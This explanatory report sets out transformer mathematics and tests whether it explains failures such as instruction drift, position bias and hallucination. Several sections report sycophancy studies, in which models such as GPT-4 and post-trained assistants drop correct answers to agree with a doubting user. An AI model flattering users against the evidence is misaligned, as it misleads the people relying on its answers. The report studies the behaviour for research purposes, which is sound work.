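# Can the mathematics of the transformer architecture explain behavioural failures in language models?

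## The transformer, and the failures to be explained

A transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences, especially text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most of today's large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use versions of that design. These models produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment, appending it, and predicting again.

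The transformer is defined by a few formulas, so mathematicians can prove things about it. Under stated conditions, for instance, the vectors that represent different words converge as attention layers are added (rank collapse), and the share of attention that any fixed set of words can receive shrinks as the text grows (attention dilution). Language models also fail in ways familiar to their users, such as agreeing with people who are wrong or no longer following an instruction from early in the conversation. An architecture-to-behaviour explanation is a claim that a failure in a model's output follows from a mathematical property of its design. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how the transformer works.

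### From text to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and uses 8,192 numbers for each, according to Serret's *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026). The basic attention formula does not depend on word order, so the model needs another way to represent it. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each token's vector. Many newer models instead rotate some of the vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position.

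From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which both read from the stream and add their outputs to it.

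### One layer, step by step

Attention first multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to produce the token's query, key and value. Serret compares this to a database, which returns the value whose key equals the query. Attention instead returns a weighted average of all the values, with more weight on those whose keys better match the query.

The match between token i's query and token j's key is their dot product, scaled by the length d of the key vectors:

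sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Without the square root, dot products of long vectors would tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would stall training. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The exponential makes every visible token's weight greater than zero, and the division makes the weights for each receiving token sum to 1, so one weight can increase only if others decrease. The attention matrix contains all these weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The block's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

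A language model must predict the next token without access to it, so the design includes a causal mask. The mask sets token i's score for every later token to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer, with vectors of 64 numbers each. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the model, notes that averaging over many positions reduces "effective resolution" and uses multiple heads to counteract this. Another matrix combines the heads' results, and the layer adds the output to the residual stream. This addition is called the residual connection.

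The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. In the original transformer, it expanded each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaced the negative numbers with zero, and compressed the result back to 512. Newer models use a smoother function instead of setting all negative numbers to zero. Information passes between tokens only in the attention block, which is why most of the theorems are about attention.

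Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. The version in *GatedV* (2026), which describes a typical present-day layer, divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained factor. Where this step sits turns out to matter. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the residual addition. The common arrangement today normalises only what goes into each block:

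U = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X′ = U + MLP(Norm(U))

Here X holds the residual streams of all the tokens as rows. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed, in theory and by experiment, that the newer placement keeps the training signal from exploding or vanishing at the start of training. But *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that this placement can make the vectors grow exponentially from layer to layer. Some recent models normalise a block's output as well as its input, and a theorem about one placement may not hold for another.

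After the last layer, one more matrix turns each token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The formulas above are still a fair description of part of nearly every current model, but they fully describe fewer and fewer of them. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which covers models up to April 2026, finds them structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at the attention step and found more change. Of 27 model releases from 2026 with enough documentation to classify, 17 were hybrids, which for example mix full attention with layers that attend only to nearby tokens or that compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. All eleven leading open-weight models in their comparison still had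 some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

### Three tokens, worked through

In this example, the text "dogs chase cats" has one token per word, and each token has a vector of two numbers: (4, 0) for "dogs", (0, 4) for "chase" and (8, 0) for "cats". The example uses one attention head, takes the vectors themselves as the values, and skips normalisation. Queries and keys are single numbers, so the square root of their dimension is 1. The trained matrices produce the keys 0, 1 and 0 for the three tokens in order, a query of ln 3 for "chase" and a query of ln 2 for "cats". The query for "dogs" makes no difference, because "dogs" can attend only to itself.

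For "chase", the scores are 0 and ln 3. Their exponentials are 1 and 3, which gives weights of 1/4 and 3/4. For "cats", the scores are 0, ln 2 and 0, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, and the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Row for | dogs | chase | cats | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| chase | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | (1, 3) |
| cats | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | (3, 2) |

The last output, for example, is ¼(4, 0) + ½(0, 4) + ¼(8, 0) = (3, 2). Each row has no negative entries and sums to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the values and cannot fall outside their range. Attention has pulled the tokens closer together, narrowing the range of their first coordinates from 0–8 to 1–4 and of their second coordinates from 0–4 to 0–3.

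The residual connection then adds the outputs to the original vectors, giving (8, 0), (1, 7) and (11, 2). The first coordinates now range from 1 to 11 and the second from 0 to 7, so the tokens are more spread out overall than they were at the start, although "dogs" and "cats" have moved slightly closer to each other. Much of the dispute in this field is about whether the averaging done by the attention matrix carries over to a whole layer, let alone to a trained model with dozens of layers.

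The same matrix illustrates four terms from linear algebra that this report uses repeatedly. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a vector that it keeps on the same line. This matrix has eigenvalues 1, 3/4 and 1/4, which are its diagonal entries because every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the vector (1, 1, 1), since averaging equal numbers gives the same number. The singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Here they are about 1.15, 0.79 and 0.21. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 3. If all the rows were equal, the rank would be 1 and every token would receive the same output. The spectrum is the full set of eigenvalues or of singular values.

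### Design, weights and context

In any transformer with a causal mask, the table's entries above the diagonal are zero and its first row is (1, 0, 0), whatever the training or the text. "Dogs" can influence all three tokens, while "cats" can influence only itself.

The 3/4, by contrast, depends on the trained weights, meaning the numbers in the matrices, and on the words in the input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives one setting of the weights that makes an attention layer return the plain average of every visible token, and another that makes a layer of the same design fetch the value at the first position.

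Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. According to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), developers usually post-train the model first on example answers and then on human preferences. In the second step, people choose between pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that this second model scores highly.

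The context is all the text the model receives when it makes a prediction. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the chatbot's operator on how it should behave. The user's messages, any documents and the model's earlier replies follow.

Experiments can partly separate these influences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, base and post-trained, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts differed by a single line, such as "I think the answer is B", so any change in the answer had to come from the context. Comparing a base model with its post-trained descendant held the design fixed and varied the weights. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that somebody in the prompt had claimed, and shifted further for a professor than for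 a stranger with a record of being wrong. When challenged with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly.

Post-training must have produced most of that caving, since the architecture was the same before and after. The deference to claims was already present in the base models, so it could come from their architecture, their pretraining on several trillion tokens, or both. This comparison cannot separate the two. Doing so would require testing an untrained network, with its initial random weights, or a model with a different architecture.

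### The failures

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user against the evidence. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user expressed doubt.

Instruction drift means that a model follows its system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on. A chatbot whose system prompt reads "Always reply in French" has drifted if it answers in English several exchanges later. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports significant drift within eight rounds of conversation in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now old models.

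Position bias is a model's tendency to use information differently depending on where it appears in the text. For example, a model might find a date in the first sentence of a long report but miss it if that sentence is moved to the middle.

Language models can fail at tasks as simple as repetition and counting. A model asked to write a word a hundred times may stop early or switch to unrelated text, and one asked to count the ones in a long row of ones may get the number wrong. These failures interest theorists because the tasks depend very little on knowledge or opinion.

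Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the model is supposed to use. In the standard example, a model is asked for a scientist's publications and returns a plausible title for a paper nobody wrote.

The architecture is a more plausible starting point for explaining some of these failures than others. Position bias, instruction drift and miscounting all concern how information from a long stretch of text reaches the current token, which the attention formula governs. Sycophancy depends on what a sentence means and who is supposed to have said it, and hallucination depends on how a sentence relates to the world. The formulas contain nothing about these things, so explaining sycophancy or hallucination from the architecture would take more steps.

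Finding a failure in every model does not show that the architecture causes it. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of sycophancy in theorem proving, found sycophancy in every model tested, but those models share much of their training as well as much of their design. They also differed in how sycophantic they were. The more capable models tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.68, though DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked fifth for capability and was the most sycophantic.

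## What an explanation from architecture has to show

Suppose a chatbot reads 500 customer reviews and reports that 60 of them mention a late delivery, when the true number is 83. A theorem about transformers could be relevant to this mistake in more than one way.

A possibility proof shows that a transformer gives the wrong answer for some setting of its weights and some input. Such proofs can be very easy to produce. For example, a transformer with every weight set to zero gives the same answer to every question, so it must miscount reviews, but this doesn't show that the transformers people use miscount them.

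A limit theorem shows that a transformer must fail once the text is long enough. It might hold for every setting of the weights within some bounds. That is a much stronger result, but it may have no bearing on 500 reviews, where a failure probably has a more immediate cause.

A causal claim is about one model and one kind of input, for example that a particular chatbot would have miscounted less often if the mathematical property had been weaker. A theorem about the architecture alone cannot establish such a claim, because its truth depends on the trained weights, so somebody has to examine the model.

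Explaining a model's behaviour by its architecture is a causal claim, even when the paper proposing the explanation consists mostly of proofs. The standards for such claims come largely from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, where researchers still argue about them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them and found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. It attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audited ten papers and argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. Six tests, adapted from arguments like these, distinguish an explanation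 from an account that merely happens to fit the behaviour.

### Test 1: The theorem's premises hold in the trained model

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions are true. In the three-token example above, attention pulled the tokens together, and the residual connection then spread them out again. A proof that leaves out the residual connection may therefore not apply to transformers that have one.

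Suppose a researcher proves that all token vectors merge in a network made only of attention, and concludes that this is why a chatbot writes bland poetry. The chatbot also has residual connections and feed-forward blocks, which the proof does not cover.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, called this sort of slippage "mathiness". One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights during training. The paper included a convergence theorem for convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, although Adam's practical use was in non-convex problems such as training neural networks. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam's practical performance had never depended on it. Lipton and Steinhardt also list one of Steinhardt's own theorems, which had little relevance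 to the algorithm it accompanied.

A false premise doesn't make the conclusion false. The token vectors in the chatbot might merge for some other reason, and a researcher can measure whether they do. But the evidence would then come from the measurement, and the theorem would only be the reason for making it.

### Test 2: The effect is large enough at realistic sizes

The softmax formula shows how a correct theorem can be useless at a given size. If every attention score lies between −B and B, the largest share of attention that one token can receive among n visible tokens is

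1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2B))

This bound goes to zero as n grows, whatever the value of B. With B = 2 and 1,000 tokens, it is about 5 per cent, which is a real constraint. With B = 10 and 100,000 tokens, it is 99.98 per cent, which is vacuous because a model could still give a single token almost all of its attention.

So a researcher fails this test if they cite the limit to explain why an assistant whose scores range from −10 to 10 missed a name in a 100,000-token contract. The assistant may well have spread its attention too thinly, but the theorem doesn't imply that it had to.

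Lipton and Steinhardt criticized a similar ambiguity in a well-known argument about why neural networks are hard to train. The argument relied on a statement that certain errors are "very close" to the best possible in high dimensions, which they found hard to check without a specific theorem. They read it partly as a claim that the gap is small for typical settings, which needs numerical evidence, and not as a claim that the gap vanishes as the dimension grows.

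### Test 3: The property and the behaviour are measured together

Many things change as a conversation gets longer, and any two of them will be correlated. One team might find that attention to the system prompt falls over a conversation in an open model, while another finds that a commercial chatbot breaks more rules in long conversations. Putting the two graphs side by side would not show that the replies with the least attention to the prompt were the ones that broke the rules. To show that, researchers would have to measure both attention and rule-breaking in the same model on the same conversations.

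*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared failures with successes for instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the word received an average attention share of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, while "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These averages contradict the simple hypothesis that the model fails because it attends to the forbidden word and not to the "Do not" in front of it, though they can hide a difference in a few individual heads. Because the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not", the attention pattern would have seemed to explain the failures if the study had looked only at them.

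An older dispute is over whether attention weights show what influenced an output at all. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

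Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight. They compared this ranking with one based on how sensitive the output was to each word and another based on how much the output changed when they deleted the word. For film reviews in the IMDb dataset, the agreement was about 0.44 with sensitivity and 0.34 with deletion, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a simpler model that processed each word without its neighbours, the agreement with sensitivity was much higher, at about 0.67.

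Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text. Often the prediction barely moved. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, within 0.01 for classification tasks. For one hostile film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but both produced the same confidently negative prediction. Changing the weights did change the predictions for the patients with diabetes, and Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words decided those predictions.

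Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but not the experiments with substitute weights. They argued that a network computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of it, so substitute weights found by a separate search for each text don't belong to any actual model. They also argued that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

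They also checked whether attention mattered for these tasks. When the network was forced to weight all words equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. Shuffling the weights on a task where they barely affect accuracy therefore proves nothing about tasks where they matter more. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance, and on some data the weights varied a lot.

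Next, they trained complete "adversarial" models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not stray as far as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. To see whether the adversarial weights were as informative as the originals, Wiegreffe and Pinter handed both to a simple network that sees each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
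|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These are F1 scores. Except on anaemia, the original weights helped much more than the adversarial ones, so they had captured something about which words matter.

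The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the model computed. They agree that the existence of adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a later view that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task.

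These small classifiers are outdated, but today's transformers give further reasons for caution. A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. The residual stream also carries information around the attention block. A graph of attention weights can therefore explain a behaviour only if an experiment supports it.

### Test 4: Changing the property changes the behaviour more than a placebo does

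Researchers can test an explanation from architecture by altering the property and checking whether the failure goes away. Almost any intervention on a network changes its output somehow, so the experiment also needs a placebo control, which is an intervention of equal strength in a place where the explanation predicts no benefit.

Say a team doubles the attention that a chatbot pays to its system prompt, and the chatbot breaks fewer rules. If doubling its attention to an old weather report in the same conversation works just as well, the explanation is in trouble. (Research on instruction drift includes an attention boost with a placebo of this kind.)

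Even a precise intervention can give misleading results. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input, save the numbers that a component produces, and insert them while the model runs on another input. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after researchers insert numbers from "The Eiffel Tower is in", the component seems to matter for locating landmarks. A more precise version replaces the numbers along only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this version can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand.

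The network copies its input x to its first and third hidden units, and the second is always zero. Its output is the third unit plus twice the second. Only the third unit contributes, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second adds nothing. For x = 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

Patching from the second case into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the patch did not change the one unit that normally carries the input to the output. The dormant unit became active because the disconnected unit differed between the two cases.

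Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect of patching the direction fell to 13.5 per cent.

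*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition of an illusion also includes intuitive, desirable explanations, and attributes the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The toy network gives the objection some support. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They answer that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

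Whichever definition is right, a successful repair is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. Glasses correct short sight, for example, even though a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. Extra attention to a system prompt might likewise compensate for a problem that began elsewhere in the model.

### Test 5: Rival causes are excluded

Suppose a paper attributes ten models' neglect of the middle of long documents to the causal mask. If all ten were trained on news articles, which put the important facts first, the paper has not ruled out the training data as the cause. Useful comparisons change only the architecture or only the data. The sycophancy study by Yao and colleagues did part of this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

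Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network with two hidden layers of three units. They had trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and on average about 536 ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and network, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another, yet all pass the usual criteria.

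Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. Larger networks made it worse, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity. These are toy networks, and the problem may be smaller in language models, but Méloux and colleagues hold that anyone who believes this has to show it.

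They also consider a pragmatic answer that accepts several incompatible explanations if each lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for some purposes, but it is less satisfactory for explaining behaviour from architecture. A developer who wants to remove a failure has to decide whether to change the design or the training data, and two explanations that fit equally well can imply different fixes.

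Untrained networks can help here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar check on BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. A simple classifier reading the network's internal numbers could still predict, to some degree, whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends repeating any analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

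For most interpretability claims, a finding that survives randomisation is a bad sign, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats it as a failure of a minimum standard. Claims about architecture are different because a property that follows from the design alone should appear even in an untrained network. If it appears only after training, then training helped to produce it. But an untrained network produces gibberish, so it can't exhibit failures such as flattering users or forgetting instructions. Testing one can show where a property comes from, but not that the property causes these failures.

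The salmon paper also points to the opposite problem, overdetermination, in which several mechanisms would each be enough to produce the behaviour. Removing the real cause may then change nothing, because another mechanism produces the same behaviour. A failed intervention is therefore evidence against an explanation, but it doesn't always disprove it.

### Test 6: The account predicts results in new models

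An explanation built to fit three models will fit them, so it has to be tested on others. Suppose its supporters attribute poor recall to fading attention, but a fourth model has the same fading attention and excellent recall. If they reply that its training must have compensated, without having said beforehand which kinds of training would do so, no result could count against the explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to turn a vague idea into a testable hypothesis. Their example concerns neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves. Nobody can say what would refute the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Predicting that such neurons exist is better but weak, since they might exist and do nothing. Predicting that accuracy will drop when researchers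 switch them off is better still, because it is a claim about causes. The strong version predicts that, on images that contain the feature, the drop will be proportional to how selective the neurons are, and compares this with a rival hypothesis that makes a different prediction.

The same steps could turn an architectural claim such as "fading attention underlies forgetfulness" into a prediction that, among models not yet tested, those whose attention fades twice as fast will forget a given instruction in about half as many turns. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a testable claim needs criteria for success or failure and a stable causal unit, so that "attention" refers to the same measured thing each time.

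Without such precision, a guess can become common knowledge. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in the distribution of numbers inside a network during training, but they never specified how to measure that change. Later papers repeated the explanation as fact, although other work suggested that it might be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation as long as authors label it. An explanation that has not yet passed these tests can still be a good hypothesis, and a theorem is a reasonable source of hypotheses.

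### The right level for an explanation

An account that passes all six tests could still face one more objection. The neuroscientist David Marr held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the machinery that carries out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same levels to organise the study of language models.

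A chatbot's praise for a terrible business plan can be explained at three levels. At the computational level, the chatbot produces the kind of reply that its training rewarded. At the algorithmic level, it might represent what the user hopes to hear and shift its verdict in that direction. At the implementation level, attention heads move information from the user's message to the reply. If researchers find the heads responsible and stop the flattery by blocking them, their account is true. But the same heads might carry the same information in a chatbot trained to be blunt, which would use it to find the plan's weak points. In that case, the heads don't explain why one chatbot flatters and the other criticises, because the difference comes from what training rewarded.

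Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations at different levels need not compete. Someone who wants to stop the flattery soon may find it useful to know which attention heads to block. The objection is also weaker for some failures than for others. The causal mask treats positions differently by design, so the implementation level is a more natural place to look for the source of position bias than for the source of flattery. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing work on the internals of these models gives only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

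The two kinds of account may meet at the algorithmic level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that experiments with prompts and experiments on a model's internals are both causal interventions that can reveal the representations and processes the model uses. An architectural explanation of flattery would need to show, at this level, how a property of the attention matrix changes the way the model represents or weighs the user's opinion, and why the result is agreement.

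## Rank collapse and oversmoothing in theory and in trained models

Attention gives each token a weighted average of the vectors it can attend to, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. If the attention matrix from the three-token example is applied repeatedly, with nothing added back between rounds, the first coordinates of "dogs", "chase" and "cats" go from 4, 0 and 8 to 4, 1 and 3, then to 4, 1.75 and 2.25. After 20 rounds, all three are within 0.02 of 4. The vectors for "chase" and "cats" approach the vector for "dogs" because "dogs" attends only to itself, while the other two mix in a share of "dogs" each round. In the long run, each round removes a quarter of the remaining difference, because the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is 3/4.

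Researchers call this loss of differences oversmoothing. Rank collapse is its extreme form, in which all the token vectors point in one direction. A language model predicts the next token from these vectors, so a fully collapsed model would make the same prediction after every word.

### How pure attention loses its differences

Each layer of a real transformer computes a new attention matrix from the tokens' current vectors instead of reusing one, and this can make the vectors merge much faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved this speedup for networks made only of attention in *Attention is not all you need*.

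An example with two tokens shows why. Put them at +a and −a on a line, and use these numbers as the queries, keys and values. Each token's score is a² with itself and −a² with the other, so the weighted average moves it from ±a to ±a·tanh(a²). For small inputs, tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) nearly equals its input, so the new position is roughly ±a³. Tokens that start at ±0.5 move to about ±0.12, then ±0.0018, then ±0.000000006. One factor of a comes from the values, which are already close together. The other two come from the scores, each of which is the product of a query and a key. When the tokens differ little, their scores differ even less, so both tokens take almost the same average.

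For the general result, let the rows of X be the token vectors, and let res(X) be what remains after subtracting from every row the one vector that best fits them all. It is zero when all tokens are identical. A single attention head outputs SA(X) = P X W_V, where P is the attention matrix and W_V holds the value weights. The one-layer bound is

‖res(SA(X))‖₁,∞ ≤ (4 ‖W_QK‖₁ ‖W_V‖₁,∞ / √d_qk) · (‖res(X)‖₁,∞)³

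Here W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, and d_qk is the dimension of a query vector. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values, ‖·‖∞ is the largest row sum, and ‖·‖₁,∞ is the square root of their product. The bound applies to one head in which every token attends to every token, with no residual connection, feed-forward block or normalisation.

If the constant in front is 1 and the starting difference is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.00195 after two and about 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. If the starting difference is 2, the bound rises to 8, then 512, then more than 130 million, which makes it vacuous. When the two-token example starts from a = 2, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and after 12 layers the two are still about 99 per cent as far apart as they were at the start.

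The proof also needs a condition that the lemma doesn't state. One step uses 1 + 2x as an upper bound for exp(x), which is correct only for x between 0 and about 1.26. As written, the proof therefore covers only tokens whose attention scores differ little.

For L layers, if ‖W_QK‖₁ ‖W_V‖₁,∞ is at most β in each of them, applying the bound repeatedly gives

‖res(output)‖₁,∞ ≤ (4β / √d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) · (‖res(X)‖₁,∞)^(3^L)

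Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because the number of layers appears in the exponent of an exponent. With H heads per layer, the constant becomes 4βH/√d_qk. When this constant is below 1, convergence is guaranteed for inputs with small differences. For BERT's 12 heads and queries of 64 numbers, β would have to be under 1/6, a tight limit on sums over hundreds of entries. Dong and colleagues consider the limit pessimistic because their attention-only networks collapsed well outside it.

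### Putting the missing parts back

The theorem can't explain the behaviour of trained language models on its own, because it assumes a model made only of attention and nobody uses one. It is more useful to examine what happens as each missing part is added back.

**Residual connections**, also known as skip connections, let a vector skip a block. Dong and colleagues wrote the output of an attention network with skip connections as a sum over paths, where each path either passes through one head or skips the layer at every layer. One path skips every layer and leaves the original tokens unchanged. To see which paths matter, they trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the corner points of a set of dots, then ran only the paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little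 better than guessing. In their view, a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

The formal result about skip connections is much weaker than the experiment. It proves only that some settings of the weights preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. The simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, which switches attention off.

According to *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024), Noci and colleagues concluded in 2022 that tokens in networks with random weights still grow alike when skip connections are present, although scaling the connections suitably can counteract this.

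Dovonon and colleagues then worked out when oversmoothing happens in a simplified network that keeps the skip connection but uses the same attention matrix and weights in every layer and omits normalisation and feed-forward blocks. Each token vector is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a part that differs between them. Attention leaves the shared part unchanged and, say, halves the differences. If the value weights multiply everything by h, each layer, including its skip connection, multiplies the shared part by 1 + h and the differences by 1 + h/2.

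With h = 1 these factors are 2 and 1.5. After ten layers the differences have grown in absolute terms, but their size relative to the shared part has fallen to 6 per cent of its initial value, so the tokens point in nearly the same direction. With h = −1/2 the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, and after ten layers the relative differences are 58 times their initial size. Without the skip connection the factors would be h and h/2, and the shared part would dominate for any h except zero. In this simplified network, the skip connection makes whether the tokens collapse depend on the trained weights.

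Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the stronger claim that adding attention's output to the residual stream almost always raises the rank of a token matrix that is below full rank. But this claim concerns exact rank, which counts (1, 0) and (1, 0.000001) as two separate directions, so a network could keep full rank while its tokens became indistinguishable in practice.

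In the bound of Dong and colleagues, feed-forward blocks multiply the constant by λ, the greatest factor by which a block can stretch the distance between two inputs. A large λ weakens the guarantee of collapse without removing it. A feed-forward block can't separate tokens that have become exactly equal, because it applies the same function to each of them. No other part of the layer can separate them either, since attention over identical values returns that same value whatever the attention weights are. Cirrincione argues that skip connections already prevent collapse in general, and that feed-forward blocks are indispensable because they compute nonlinear features that attention cannot.

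Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, found a mistake in the argument. The argument treats normalisation as rescaling the columns of the token matrix, which the value weights could absorb, but normalisation rescales each token, and the tokens are the rows.

With the correction, tokens still merge under fairly general conditions if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but with other value matrices they may not. In one of Wu and colleagues' constructions, the first token is at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.87), with a causal mask and equal attention weights, and the value matrix turns (x, y) into (x, 2x + y). The first token attends only to itself and stays where it is. Attention averages the second token with the first, which gives (−0.25, 0.07),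 and the value matrix turns that into (−0.25, −0.43). Scaling this back to length 1 returns the second token to its starting position, (−0.5, −0.87), so the two remain apart however many layers follow. Without the scaling, the second token would drift to (0, 1) and merge with the first.

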